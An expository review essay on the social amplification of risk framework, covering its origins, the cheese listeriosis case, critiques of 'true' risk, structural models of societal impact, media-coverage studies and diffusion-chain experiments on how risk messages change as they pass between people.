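# The Social Amplification of Risk: How Alarm About an Event Spreads Beyond Its Direct Harm

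## What the framework says, and the dispute over "real" risk

The social amplification of risk is the process by which people and institutions strengthen or weaken alarm about a hazard as they pass information about it to one another. The phrase comes from a framework, often shortened to SARF, that eight researchers, most of them at Clark University in Massachusetts, published in 1988. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why events that technical experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public concern and large social and economic harm, and why some serious hazards draw little notice. Scholars have since applied the framework to nuclear accidents, food scares, epidemics, opioids and vaccines.

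The puzzle arises from the way technical analysts measure risk. They usually multiply two numbers:

risk = probability of a harmful event × magnitude of the harm

By this measure, a hazard that is certain to kill one person a year is as bad as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a thousand people, but most people care which they face. Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the institute Decision Research in Oregon and one of the eight, had spent years asking people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether the risk is voluntary, how familiar it is, how much control people have over it and whether it could kill many at once. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Slovic used the term "dread" for the quality of hazards that people see as catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and uncontrollable. He found that the more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted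 government to regulate it.

Kasperson and colleagues accepted that mental shortcuts bias some of these judgements. They also held that people were right to weigh things the formula leaves out, such as who bears the risk and whether its managers respond in time. But research on perception did not explain the scale of the consequences. One person's dread of reactors, for example, does not explain how an accident at one plant raises costs at all the others. To explain that, they needed an account of how information travels and what people do with it.

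### From an event to its ripples

The framework's outline comes from communications theory. A source sends a cluster of signals through intermediate transmitters to a receiver, and each transmitter strengthens some signals, weakens others, adds or drops a few, and sends on a new message. Writers on risk mostly reserve "amplification" for strengthening signals and call weakening them "attenuation".

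The chain starts with a risk event, which is an accident, release, discovery or report that makes a hazard visible and sends out information about it. For example, the news that a chemical has been in a town's water for ten years is a risk event on the day it comes out. The information then reaches what Kasperson and colleagues called amplification stations, which are any people, groups or institutions that receive it, alter it and pass it on. Their list runs from the scientist who assesses the risk through agencies, news media and activist organisations to opinion leaders and circles of friends. A station can change the information when receiving it and again when passing it on. It takes in only a fraction of what arrives. Its members interpret that fraction, draw inferences, attach values, discuss it with their peers, and decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it.

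A message can contain facts, inferences, evaluations and symbols, and a station can change any of them. Suppose a regulator measures a factory's daily emissions in milligrams. One person infers that the emissions threaten health, another adds that they exceed the legal limit, and a third speaks of "big business". Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or deleting symbols such as "big business" may be the most powerful single way to change a message.

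They named four attributes of information that matter. The first is volume, regardless of accuracy. Repeated stories hold attention on one hazard, draw it away from others and bring old accidents to mind. Balanced coverage may not undo the effect because, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg put it, it is harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. The second is dispute. When experts contradict each other in public, listeners conclude that nobody understands the hazard, and official spokespeople lose credibility. The third is dramatization, which works through memory and imagination. The 1988 example is the headline "Thousands Dead!" after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. The fourth is symbolic connotation, which Renn illustrated in *Concepts and guidelines for risk communication* with two journalists covering the same leak at a waste repository. One writes of state-of-the-art technology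 for monitoring emissions, the other of a toxic dump that is poisoning the air and water.

People then respond to the information through four pathways. In the first, individuals use heuristics, or rules of thumb, and their own values to decide which risks are worth worrying about. In the second, social groups bring risks into their disputes. Once a hazard becomes a campaign issue, partisans harden their positions and interpret later news to fit them. The other two pathways are signal value and stigma.

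An event's signal value is the extent to which people take it as evidence that a risk is new, worse than they believed, or badly managed. Kasperson and colleagues contrasted a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. The wreck may kill many people and still disturb few beyond the families and friends of the dead, because everyone knows roughly how and how often trains fail. A small reactor accident, such as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, can alarm a whole country if people take it as evidence that the operators do not understand or control the reactor, since a worse accident may then follow. On this view, people use an accident to judge how likely and how severe future accidents might be, so a death toll of zero does little to reassure them once they doubt their earlier estimate of the risk. Signal value also explains why reassurance can fail. Kasperson and colleagues'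 examples of potentially high-signal events include a regulator's statement that a contaminant in drinking water poses very little risk compared with other risks. Residents may take this to mean that the managers do not care about those who will be harmed.

Stigma is a lasting negative image that makes people avoid a place, product, technology or group. Sociologists had used the term for people, and the 1988 framework extended it to polluted environments such as Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on buried chemical waste.

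People act on their interpretation of an event, and their actions lead to secondary impacts such as lost sales, falling house prices, new regulation, higher insurance costs, protest and distrust of institutions. People then react to these impacts, causing further ones. The spread of secondary impacts to other firms, industries, places, technologies or times is called the ripple effect. People's responses can also affect the physical hazard. If protesters blockade a road to a waste site after a lorry accident, they may make another accident more likely.

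Attenuation happens through the same stations. The examples from 1988 are indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground), smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, the carcinogenic mould poisons found in peanut butter. People need some attenuation, since nobody could attend to every hazard they meet in a day. Radon shows how harmful attenuation can come about. Renn recounts that Joel Nobel, a physician in Philadelphia, measured a concentration in his own home in 1981 that was nearly fourteen times the level often regarded as safe. Nobel had good contacts in the national press but got only passing attention, because no agency or social group would take up the matter and act as a second station. In 1985 a worse case alarmed the State of Pennsylvania, which began a statewide survey. National newspapers covered radon at length and federal agencies took more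 interest only after that.

The scientists and officials who first describe a hazard can amplify one part of it and attenuate another before any journalist reports on it. Kasperson and colleagues gave the example of ethylene dibromide, or EDB, a pesticide used to fumigate soil and grain. When the US Environmental Protection Agency acted on EDB in 1984, the public was already anxious about chemicals in food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure. Its staff knew well that leaded petrol also released significant amounts of EDB into the air. Journalists, politicians and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from contaminated food and water, but not about EDB in the air.

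### A contaminated cheese

The stages are easier to follow in a single case. Kasperson and colleagues briefly describe what happened to Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prestigious soft cheese, based on a newspaper report of 1 January 1988. Switzerland recalled 200 tons of the cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it all burned. French makers of the same cheese were delighted at first, but then worldwide consumption, from all producers, fell by over 25%, and they suffered along with the Swiss.

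The 1988 account omits the illness. Büla, Bille and Glauser, in *An Epidemic of Food-Borne Listeriosis in Western Switzerland* (1995), counted 122 cases of listeriosis, a bacterial infection, between 1983 and 1987, compared with 28 in the previous nine years. Of the 122 patients, 65 were newborns or pregnant women. The other 57 were adults, and 18 of them died. Food Safety News' *A dozen cases and two dead in listeria outbreak* (2018) reports 33 deaths in total, while Swissinfo's *Listeria outbreak under control* reports 30 "deaths and miscarriages". Investigators suspected a common source early on, but their first comparison of patients with healthy people did not identify it. In 1987 a third such study linked the disease to Vacherin cheese. The odds of illness were about eight times higher among people who ate it, and laboratories found the same strains in patients, cheese and factories.

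The risk event was a discovery, made after the disease had returned for several winters. Governments were the next stations. Swiss authorities stopped production and export. In Britain, according to Hansard (1987), the health minister Edwina Currie told Parliament that no more than 30 or 40 kilograms of the season's cheese had arrived, and that the government had warned the whole public on 25 November because it was unsure how much shops had sold. The warning was a strong signal about a very small quantity of cheese, though the reason for it was sensible enough.

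The middle of the chain can only be inferred, because Kasperson and colleagues gave no figures on press coverage or on what shoppers believed. Burning 200 tons of a luxury food was dramatic. The discovery also had high signal value, because a familiar product had carried a deadly bacterium for years without anyone noticing. Shoppers seem to have avoided the name of the cheese more than the dairies under recall, which is how stigma works. The behavioural response was to stop buying the cheese. The secondary impacts were the fall in consumption and, according to Swissinfo, the closure of twelve cheese-makers. The ripple was the damage to French firms outside the recall.

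This is an excellent example of a ripple, but the event was not minor, since some thirty people had died. A sales figure from the first weeks also cannot show how long the avoidance lasted. Calling the drop amplification, in the sense of overreaction, requires knowing how far consumption should have fallen, which is hard to judge. Listeria can grow in soft cheeses generally, and a shopper in December 1987 had no easy way of knowing that a French Vacherin was safe.

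### Is there a correct signal?

Steve Rayner and Arie Rip raised this difficulty in commentaries that the journal printed alongside the original article. As *Managing the social amplification of risk* (Busby and Onggo, 2012) summarises the objection, talk of amplifying suggests that an accurate risk signal exists outside society, which then turns it up or down. That is hard to believe where expertise is thin or experts disagree. Rip warned that if risk managers treat the public response as a distorted copy of the expert one, they will see their job as correcting the public, when it may be the experts who are wrong.

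Kasperson and colleagues gave a reply of sorts in the original article, where they wrote that there is "no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk", and that the ways people inform each other and respond help determine how large a risk is. They added that amplification through public reaction can make an assessment more complete, because conventional analysts count deaths, injuries and damage but leave out lawsuits, lost confidence in institutions and the burden of new regulation, and so underestimate the consequences of some events. The EDB case supports the narrower point that expert signals are already selected. So does Renn's observation that risk assessors deliberately exclude information about suffering, responsibility and unfairness so that they can compare events. By 1992 Kasperson and colleagues had settled on a middle position, that risk is partly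 an objective threat of harm and partly a social construction.

These statements are partly compatible with a puzzle defined by expert ratings. The 1988 wording is "minor risks or risk events, as assessed by technical experts", and one can use an expert rating as a reference line without believing it to be true, much as one can measure height from sea level. But Kasperson and colleagues also warned of "underestimation and underresponse" to radon and smoking, which assumes that the expert ratings of those risks are accurate. Their position is consistent only if expert assessments are right about smoking but incomplete about reactors. Both may well be so, but that judgement comes from evidence about smoking and reactors, not from the framework.

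The corrective claim can also become circular. If lost sales and new regulations count as part of the risk, any scare that ruins an industry is justified by the ruin it caused. The claim is persuasive where the public notices something the analysts missed, such as incompetent management, but much less so where the only additional harm comes from the alarm itself. Renn, who co-wrote the 1988 proposal, seems to have preferred a narrower definition elsewhere. Renn's guidelines use "risk" for harm to health and the environment, and treat social and political effects as secondary. This avoids the circularity but gives up part of what was bold in the 1988 proposal.

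The 1992 position is easier to defend, because listeria kills people regardless of what they believe about it, while who is to blame and how much danger is tolerable in a cheese can only be settled within a society. But it offers no method for separating the objective part of an actual response from the constructed part. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a later review by some of the same circle, still uses the old definition, in which amplification happens to hazards that experts assess as relatively low in risk. The review also reports that researchers who applied the framework to the opioid crisis in the United States found it useful for organising the history but could not use it to determine whether society's response had been appropriate.

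The framework is also ambiguous about what grows. In the James Hutton Institute blog post *It was like the Titanic* (2019), a researcher asks whether an amplified risk is louder or riskier. If it is louder, there is no scale for judging when it is too loud. If it is riskier, attenuation should mean less risky, which is plainly false, since inattention made the danger worse before the 2017 fire that destroyed Grenfell Tower in London. This objection is sound against loose usage, but it is much weaker if "amplification" and "attenuation" refer only to signals and responses. Their effect on physical harm is then a separate question, and either can increase or reduce it.

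### Amplification as something people accuse each other of

Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, proposed a more drastic change to the framework. They treated amplification as an attribution rather than a property of a response. In their account, it is a claim one party makes about another to explain why the other seems too worried, or not worried enough. They pointed out that people had expressed the concept long before 1988, in phrases like "crying wolf" and "scare-mongering", and that they use it to pass judgement, sometimes excusing the exaggeration and sometimes not.

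The evidence came from ten focus groups in Britain and interviews with 13 other people about outbreaks of animal diseases that can infect humans, such as bird flu. The 60 focus group participants included mothers of young children, livestock farmers, vets and food safety officials, and the interviewees included virologists and journalists. Busby and Onggo report that the accusations were roughly symmetrical. They had expected experts to say that lay people exaggerate or underplay risks. They had also expected lay people to correct their first impressions using official advice, but found no sign of this. One group thought that a 2007 outbreak of bird flu at Holton, in England, was a serious danger, and attributed the official assurance that the risk was very small to a conspiracy between industry and government. Some participants said the press sensationalised bird flu, whereas virologists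 tended to say that journalists played it down because they did not understand the science. Staff at one agency believed they had to correct farmers, who took too few precautions, and consumers, who boycotted safe products.

The sample is small, and the analysts started with attributed amplification and attenuation as categories, so it is not surprising that they found both. They had predicted deference, so their failure to find it is more informative.

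The reformulation does not require anyone to know the true risk. It treats experts as parties to the dispute like everyone else, and it lets researchers study how people react to each other's reactions, which is hard to do if risk is pictured as a signal passing down a line. Busby and Onggo built a simulation on this basis, in which a risk manager and a public each discount what the other says for expected bias. The manager's and the public's views of the risk drifted considerably further apart than in a version without such discounting. In the more complex versions, public anxiety stayed high and economic activity stayed low after the simulated outbreak had ended. The model shows only what follows from its assumptions, but it gives a reason why a scare might outlast its cause without anyone behaving foolishly.

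The attribution view gives up the ability to say that a response is out of proportion. Its supporters accept this, and some welcome it. *Risk, flora and fauna*, a 2016 conference abstract, holds that democratic policy is and ought to be made in politics and that quantitative tools should not try to trump the social process. That stance is reasonable for a contested risk such as bird flu in 2007, but not for smoking, where experts had decades of mortality data. The most important fact about the smoking dispute is that the doctors were right, and this would be missing from an account that reported only that doctors accused smokers of attenuating the risk and smokers accused doctors of amplifying it.

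Researchers can study amplification without believing in a true level of risk. They can choose and state a measure, such as deaths, the number of people exposed or an expert rating, and ask why some events draw far more response per unit than others. A larger response is not necessarily a mistake, since the measure may not capture what people were responding to.

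## What comparisons of many events and of news coverage show

Some critics argue that the framework cannot be tested because it allows for alarm to either grow or fade, so it can describe any response to an accident after the fact. Kasperson and colleagues concede much of this in their 2022 review. They call it a conceptual framework rather than a theory and do not claim that it predicts outcomes, but they defend it as a way to generate testable hypotheses. HSE (2001), a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, similarly concluded that the framework was useful for raising questions but did not fully explain how a varied press and its readers affect one another.

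The defence is reasonable as long as some of the hypotheses could turn out to be false, and at least two of the 1988 claims could. The first is that deaths and damage affect society mainly through news coverage and public reaction. The second is that an event's signal value matters more to people than its death toll. The researchers who proposed the framework set out to test both.

### Exposure and casualties

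In *The Social Amplification of Risk: Theoretical Foundations and Empirical Applications*, Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992) compared 128 events covered by The New York Times, mostly from about the previous ten years. The events included plane crashes, vaccine injuries, chemical spills and reports of possible dangers.

Each measure came from a different source. Three experts at Clark University scored each event's physical harm, including how many people it had exposed and how many it had injured or killed. A news database provided the amount of coverage. Students at the University of Oregon read a very short version of each story, such as "Child suffers brain damage from routine vaccination". They rated how worrying it was, how well the people in charge were managing such risks, and how far they would go to reduce those risks, for instance by signing a petition or joining a group. Panels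 of 12 experts rated the political and economic impact.

Exposure predicted the students' perceptions better than casualties did. *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993), which uses largely the same data, reports that worry correlated .42 with the number of people exposed and −.04 with the number harmed, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. A collision between a van and a pickup truck that killed five people moved the students to almost no action (1.15 on a scale that ran to 8), whereas the news of EDB in pancake mix scored 5.08. A voluntary recall of chocolate bars contaminated with salmonella got one of the best ratings for management, apparently because the students took it as a sign that somebody was paying attention.

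Renn and colleagues saw much "rationality" in this. The number of people exposed is a better guide than the number hurt to how much harm the next failure could do. This is a fair defence of how the students judged evidence, but a weaker one of their priorities, because one more fatal collision has little signal value, yet road safety may be where a petition would save the most lives.

Another reason for caution is that most of the events killed or injured few people. On the experts' nine-point scale, the average score for casualties was 1.71, and no event scored above 6. Scores that vary so little are less likely to correlate with other measures. Still, they varied enough for casualties to correlate .36 with both the number of news stories and economic impact. The students' indifference to casualties is therefore probably real, but somewhat exaggerated by the choice of events.

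The results for the news media were less expected. Coverage correlated only .17 with perceived managerial incompetence, and Renn and colleagues found no path from coverage to intended action. But every student read the same sort of one-line summary whether the event had produced no further stories or two thousand, and for many of the events that summary may have been all they ever read. The design therefore cannot show that the press has little influence on public opinion. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own version of the study, and for this reason did not try to estimate the effect of coverage on perceptions.

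### A model of societal impact

Burns and colleagues worked with 108 events, very probably the 128 with 20 natural hazards removed. They do not say so, but they list six classes of hazard, none of them natural, and at one point refer to a taxonomy of seven. The two studies therefore analyze the same body of data, and their agreement should not count as a replication.

The 1993 analysis used a structural model, a set of regression equations linked by arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects. Each arrow has a coefficient. The one from media coverage to societal impact is .32, so an event one standard deviation above average in coverage tends to be .32 standard deviations above average in impact, other things being equal. The four factors with arrows leading directly to societal impact were coverage, public response (the students' worry and willingness to act), casualties and property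 damage. Together they explained about 62% of the variance in the panels' impact ratings across events.

"Event scale", which combines the number of people exposed with the area affected, had no direct arrow to impact. Its influence ran along three routes, and the effect along each route is the product of the coefficients on the way:

- from event scale to media coverage, then to societal impact: .35 × .32 = .11
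- from event scale to public response, then to societal impact: .44 × .50 = .22
- from event scale to the perceived risk of future harm, then to public response, then to societal impact: .66 × .24 × .50 = .08

The total effect was .41. More than half of it came through the direct public response, about a quarter through news coverage, and the rest through people's fear that the event would happen again. Casualties had a total effect of only .17, roughly half of it through coverage, and had no significant path to public response. Perceived managerial incompetence had a total effect of .23, almost entirely through public response. These results are close to what Kasperson and colleagues had claimed in 1988.

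The area affected was a much better indicator of "scale" than the number of people exposed, with coefficients of .94 and .68. The students may have been responding to hazards that spread over a wide area, such as acid rain or polluted groundwater, as much as to large numbers of people in danger.

Burns and colleagues repeated the exercise with a new group of Oregon students and 12 new panellists, who rated the same events. The model kept the same paths, but many of the coefficients changed considerably. The coefficient for the path from event scale to public response fell from .44 to .13, and the one from perceived incompetence to public response rose from .42 to .60. Burns and colleagues published total effects only for the first round, so the rest of this table comes from multiplying out their other coefficients in the same way.

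| Total effect on societal impact | First raters | Second raters | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event scale | .41 | .26 | .32 |
| Property damage | .25 | .28 | .30 |
| Perceived managerial incompetence | .23 | .30 | .29 |
| Casualties | .17 | .30 | .22 |

The order of importance changed with the second raters. Casualties, which ranked last in the first round, matched perceived incompetence and ranked above event scale. The path from casualties to coverage also fell from .28 to .13, although the new raters supplied neither of those measures, so some of the instability must come from the model itself. In both rounds, coverage and public response had sizeable paths to impact, perceived incompetence worked through public response, and casualties had no path to public response. The popular summary of this research, that exposure matters more than deaths, is well supported for what worries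 students, but for an event's eventual impact on society it depends on the first set of raters.

The study's design limits what even the stable results can show. Burns and colleagues chose events to fill the classes of a taxonomy, not at random, so the coefficients describe these 108 events better than they describe hazards in general. All the events came from an index to The New York Times, so the sample excludes any hazard the newspaper ignored. It therefore misses the most thoroughly attenuated hazards, although the framework is meant to explain attenuation as well as amplification. The study measured public response by students' stated intentions, and people sign fewer petitions than they say they will. The model also leaves out dread.

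The most serious doubt concerns the link between coverage and impact. The panellists judged impact partly from news reports, and heavily covered events must have been easier to remember as important. Their ratings of political and economic impact correlated .95, as if they had been forming one overall impression. Impact may also lead to coverage, because lawsuits and new regulations are news and generate follow-up stories for years. Burns and colleagues thought that they had probably overestimated the direct influence of coverage. They suggested measuring impact better, which would mean replacing the panels' judgements with something like sales or compliance costs.

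### Whether coverage changes belief

To find out whether news changes what people think, researchers need to question them before the news arrives, which is difficult because nobody knows which hazard will be next. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) reports attitude data from before, during and after the spring of 1999, when the British press reported heavily on the risks of genetically modified food. Worrying but unpublished research findings had set off the coverage.

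People's perception of the risk rose with the reporting and fell as it subsided. Their perception of the benefits also fell, but did not recover. Frewer and colleagues describe this loss as apparently permanent, while Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, say more cautiously that it lasted a year or more after the first reports. Trust in the institutions that regulate food did not change.

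The rise and fall of perceived risk is about what Kasperson and colleagues would have predicted, but the other two results fit their framework less well. They list distrust of institutions as a secondary impact, yet it did not appear here, even though this was a food scare in a country that had just been through BSE, or mad cow disease. The framework has mostly dealt with risks and barely covers a fall in perceived benefit. That fall may be the more important effect commercially, because a shopper who no longer fears a product but sees no point in it still won't buy it.

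The surveys have no comparison group, since the whole country was reading the same newspapers, and other things were happening at the same time. A UK Parliament note lists the gradual loss of confidence in food after BSE, a broad coalition of critics formed between 1996 and 1998, and prominent people who sided with the campaign. These developments took years, so they cannot easily explain a rise and a fall that happened much faster. The supermarkets' bans are harder to rule out as an explanation. According to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*, Marks & Spencer banned genetically modified ingredients in March 1999, and Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco followed. A ban by a respected grocer might well alarm people at first, but it would later give them a sensible reason to worry less, because the food was disappearing from the shops. The press may therefore have had less to do with the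 recovery than the timing suggests.

American surveys cast further doubt on the idea that public concern rises and falls with the amount of coverage. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Media changes perceptions of genetically engineered crops* (2006) quotes the researchers Shanahan and Besley on their surveys in New York and nationwide, conducted while coverage of agricultural biotechnology was declining from a peak in about 2001. Support for the technology fell as well. This does not quite contradict the British result, since support depends on perceived benefits as well as risk, and perceived benefits did not recover in Britain either when newspaper coverage declined. Opinion did not return to its starting point in either country.

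### What gets into the news

Most research that cites the framework does not measure what people believe. Kasperson and colleagues note in their review that scholars have put more effort into measuring coverage than into studying how it influences perceptions. Studies of coverage can still answer the narrower question of whether the press covers hazards in proportion to the harm they do.

Studies of whether news coverage reflects the seriousness of hazards appear to conflict. Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues (1996), in *Media Coverage of Hazard Events*, tested the common belief that journalists exaggerate risks. A magazine report on Freudenburg's work, *Media underplay technology hazards*, gives the number of events as 128, so this study probably used the Clark collection too. Coverage seemed to depend on an event's size and severity, and Freudenburg suggested that reporters might even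 be underplaying the dangers of technology. Singer and Endreny, in *Reporting on Risk*, found essentially no relationship between how much coverage a hazard received and how many deaths it caused. More recently, Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* counted one newspaper mention for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one article for every three homicides, and 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

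Both findings can be true because they use different units. Among the spills and crashes that newspapers cover, the bigger ones get more stories. But the leading causes of death kill patients one at a time and seldom produce an event to report. Whether coverage looks proportionate therefore depends largely on whether a study compares events or causes of death. The comparison by cause of death is more informative for the framework because it includes hazards that never become risk events.

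A related weakness of studying single scares is that a researcher who searches the archives for "swine flu" will find a surge of stories but can't tell whether it was large by the standards of the time. To provide that comparison, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, collected 271,854 articles published by 17 American news outlets between January 2000 and July 2021. Each contained the word "risk" and at least one related term such as "harm", "threat" or "safety". The researchers used a topic model, a program that groups articles by the words that tend to occur together, to sort them into 32 topics, which they arranged under seven headings, from business to technology.

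They then removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends and flagged 237 days on which one of the seven categories had abnormally heavy coverage. To count as a "signal event", a story had to account for at least two such days within a month, with 15 or more articles on each. Only 14 stories qualified, four of them in health. These stories stayed in the news for an average of 40 days and made up about 3% of all the articles. Dramatic amplification is therefore rare even in the news, and most reporting on risk is routine.

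Coverage of the "War on Terror" and of COVID-19, unlike that of the other episodes, spread from one category into others, and while COVID-19 dominated the news, reporting on other risks shrank. Kasperson and colleagues had argued in 1988 that repeated stories about one hazard draw attention away from others, and Bryce and colleagues believe their study is the first to demonstrate this empirically. Some of the neglected risks may also have been less dangerous at the time, since people who stay at home have fewer accidents, but article counts cannot show whether they were.

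The study measures only attention. Its "signal events" are bursts of articles, whereas signal value in the 1988 sense depends on what people infer from an event, and Bryce and colleagues did not ask anyone. They also did not compare the coverage with a measure of harm, so a burst may have been proportionate. The search terms also favour hazards that journalists already describe as risks. Singer and Endreny noticed that the papers they monitored ran numerous stories about the space shuttle but never mentioned its dangers until Challenger exploded. A search for the word "risk" would have missed all of those earlier stories.

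### Social media

Social media seems to offer better evidence, because members of the public pass on the signals themselves and leave a record of doing so. Some researchers have therefore treated the sharing of a message as amplification, which they can count. But a person may share a post to mock it. The platform's ranking software also decides which posts people see, so, as Kasperson and colleagues observe, the amplification may be much less social than it looks.

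Hopfer and colleagues made better use of such data by examining who was saying what in Twitter posts about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the review, they showed that social media can amplify a risk for some audiences while attenuating it for others. A study that combines all the posts into a single curve can miss this. If half the users grow more alarmed and half more dismissive, the total volume of posts rises, but the average level of concern may not change. Even so, posts record only what people chose to write in public. A user whose messages become more anxious may have become more anxious, or may have found that anxious messages get more replies.

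Ng and colleagues came closer to measuring what people believed. They compared how traditional and social media shaped perceptions of two hazards, dengue fever and the haze from forest fires, and found social media much more effective, possibly because users could easily share pictures of the haze. But people could also see the smoke for themselves, and those who were already coughing had good reason to look for photographs of it. Without some control over who sees which message, researchers cannot tell how much of the worry came from the pictures and how much from the smoke itself.

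## What experiments on messages about risk show

In a diffusion chain, experimenters choose what the first participant reads. That participant passes it on to a second, who passes it on to a third, as in the children's game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method before 1932 with a Native American story, which British participants gradually altered to fit their own culture. In a real scare, later reports may be more alarming because the hazard has got worse or because journalists have learned more. In a chain, no news arrives from outside, so any change in the message comes from the people who relayed it. Unlike a historical event, a chain can also be repeated many times from the same material to see whether the message changes in the same way.

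### Triclosan by word of mouth

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how people pass on information about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute. They ran 15 chains averaging ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google's results for "triclosan", then talked with a second person for as long as the two liked. The first person then left, a third came in, and the second passed on what they had heard, and so on down the chain.

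Most of the facts soon disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them reached the next position and three reached the end, all distorted. People in the chain introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of what one chain contained at the first position was missing from another chain at the same position, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding, although both had started from the same articles.

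Coders also marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. Both positive and negative statements became rarer, but the positive ones disappeared faster. The fitted curves imply that about 24% of the original number of negative statements remained by the tenth position, compared with 11% of the positive ones. Amplification here therefore means that the ratio of negative to positive statements rose as the message shrank, even though the last listeners heard fewer warnings than the first.

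The articles were already one-sided. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) later used the same six articles in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* and coded 36% of the statements in them as negative and only 9% as positive. This doesn't explain why the imbalance grew, unless several articles gave the same warnings and readers remembered them better because they were repeated, which seems quite possible.

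Moussaïd and colleagues concluded that people change a message to fit their own view and that the changed message then influences the next person. Participants who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and keep alarming ones, but the correlation was modest (.25), and they gave their opinions after the conversations, so what they heard may have influenced those opinions. Popovic and colleagues provide better evidence because they asked about triclosan before anyone read anything. The answers correlated .29 with how negative people's messages later were.

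The evidence for influence is weaker than it looks. Participants' views moved more towards a message the further it was from their starting view, with a correlation of .55. But the movement and the distance are both calculated by subtracting the same starting score, so they can correlate even if messages have no effect. If the starting, message and final scores were unrelated and had equal spread, the correlation would be .5. The starting score was also a rating of chemicals in food and cosmetics generally, because participants did not know about triclosan.

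### How a small bias could grow

To study the process without so much noise, Moussaïd and colleagues simulated it. Each simulated person has a view of the risk between 0 (harmless) and 1 (extremely dangerous). The message has a signal, which is the share of its non-neutral statements that are negative. On hearing it, the person moves part of the way towards it:

new view = old view + s × (signal − old view)

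Here s is the strength of influence, which they estimated at 0.45. The person then alters the message. With a probability equal to the new view, it gains a negative statement, and otherwise it loses one. Positive statements change the opposite way. (The paper prints these probabilities the other way round, but its results only make sense in this direction.)

Suppose that everyone starts at 0.8, s is 0.5, and the first message has ten positive and ten negative statements. The first listener moves to 0.65 and passes on an average of 10.3 negative statements and 9.7 positive ones. The next listener ends up slightly more worried and shifts the message slightly more toward the negative, as does everyone after that. Eventually almost no positive statements are left, and a new listener who starts at 0.8 moves to 0.9, so a message that began balanced has made a worried group more worried. In chains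 of people who disagree, the shifts partly cancel out, while in a chain of neutral people, chance alone can tip the message either way.

The growth depends on the model's assumption that a speaker at 0.8 keeps adding negative statements even to a message that is already 95% negative. If speakers instead edited messages towards their own view, the signal would settle near 0.8 and nobody would become more extreme. It is hard to tell from the conversations which rule people follow, because only ten of the 15 chains had a tenth member.

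*The echo in flu-vaccination echo chambers* (Giese, Neth and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment in which 429 people, chosen for their views, passed information about flu vaccination along three-person chains, some like-minded and some mixed. Participants passed on information that suited their attitudes, but they were reluctant to change their minds, and anti-vaccine attitudes did not grow. A press summary, the University of Erfurt's *immun gegen informationen*, adds that views did not become more extreme in like-minded groups, where the simulation predicts the most growth. Three links are probably too few for a fair test of the model. Still, most adults already have an opinion about flu vaccines, while hardly anyone has one about triclosan, so amplification by word of mouth may mainly be a problem for unfamiliar hazards.

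### Whether dread drives it

Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested in *Bad News Has Wings* whether messages about dreaded hazards become more negative than others as they pass from person to person. The 154 participants, whose average age was about 23, wrote messages online in 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents totalling about 1,500 words, with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth person. On one branch, that person read the previous message and the original documents, and on the other, only the message. Both branches continued to an eighth person.

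Messages became more negative along the chains. Overall, negative statements made up 74% of the positive and negative content in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food chains. Seeing the documents again made the sixth person more accurate, with a distortion rate of 20% compared with 61% for the sixth person who did not see them again, and added many new statements to the message. But in the nuclear chains these messages were still more negative than those of the first participants, who had read the same documents. Jagiello and Hills suggest that a negative message from a peer led readers to pick out the negative half of a balanced text. The food chains had not drifted significantly, so there was little drift to correct.

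This result is discouraging for an agency that hopes to calm a scare by publishing the facts again, but it is based on seven people. The two branches did not differ significantly in negativity (p = .157), and with seven messages on each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. It shows that the documents failed to restore the original balance, but not that they had no effect.

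Participants with more prior knowledge were somewhat less influenced by negative messages. Among the third who rated their own knowledge lowest, the negativity of the message they received correlated .54 with the rise in their perceived risk, compared with .34 among the highest third. In a separate regression that controlled for people's initial views and knowledge, more negative messages still went with larger rises in perceived risk. This is better evidence than the triclosan correlation that messages influence readers. More knowledgeable participants also tended to write less negative messages, though this tendency was not statistically significant in the nuclear chains.

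The evidence that dread speeds up amplification is much weaker. If it did, negativity should have risen more steeply in the nuclear chains, but the interaction between topic and chain position was far from significant (p = .622). Jagiello and Hills emphasise that the rise was significant for nuclear energy and not for food additives, but this can happen even when the underlying trends are the same. Participants' perceived risk also rose about equally for both topics (p = .806).

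Each condition used only one topic, so any difference between nuclear energy and food additives could explain the results. The documents contained equal numbers of negative statements, but those on nuclear energy described Chernobyl's fallout and lumps in children's thyroids, while those on food additives dealt mostly with headaches, allergies and hyperactivity. The details about nuclear energy may be easier to remember whether or not the technology arouses dread. Jagiello and Hills acknowledge that their topics differed in many ways and suggest using invented hazards instead.

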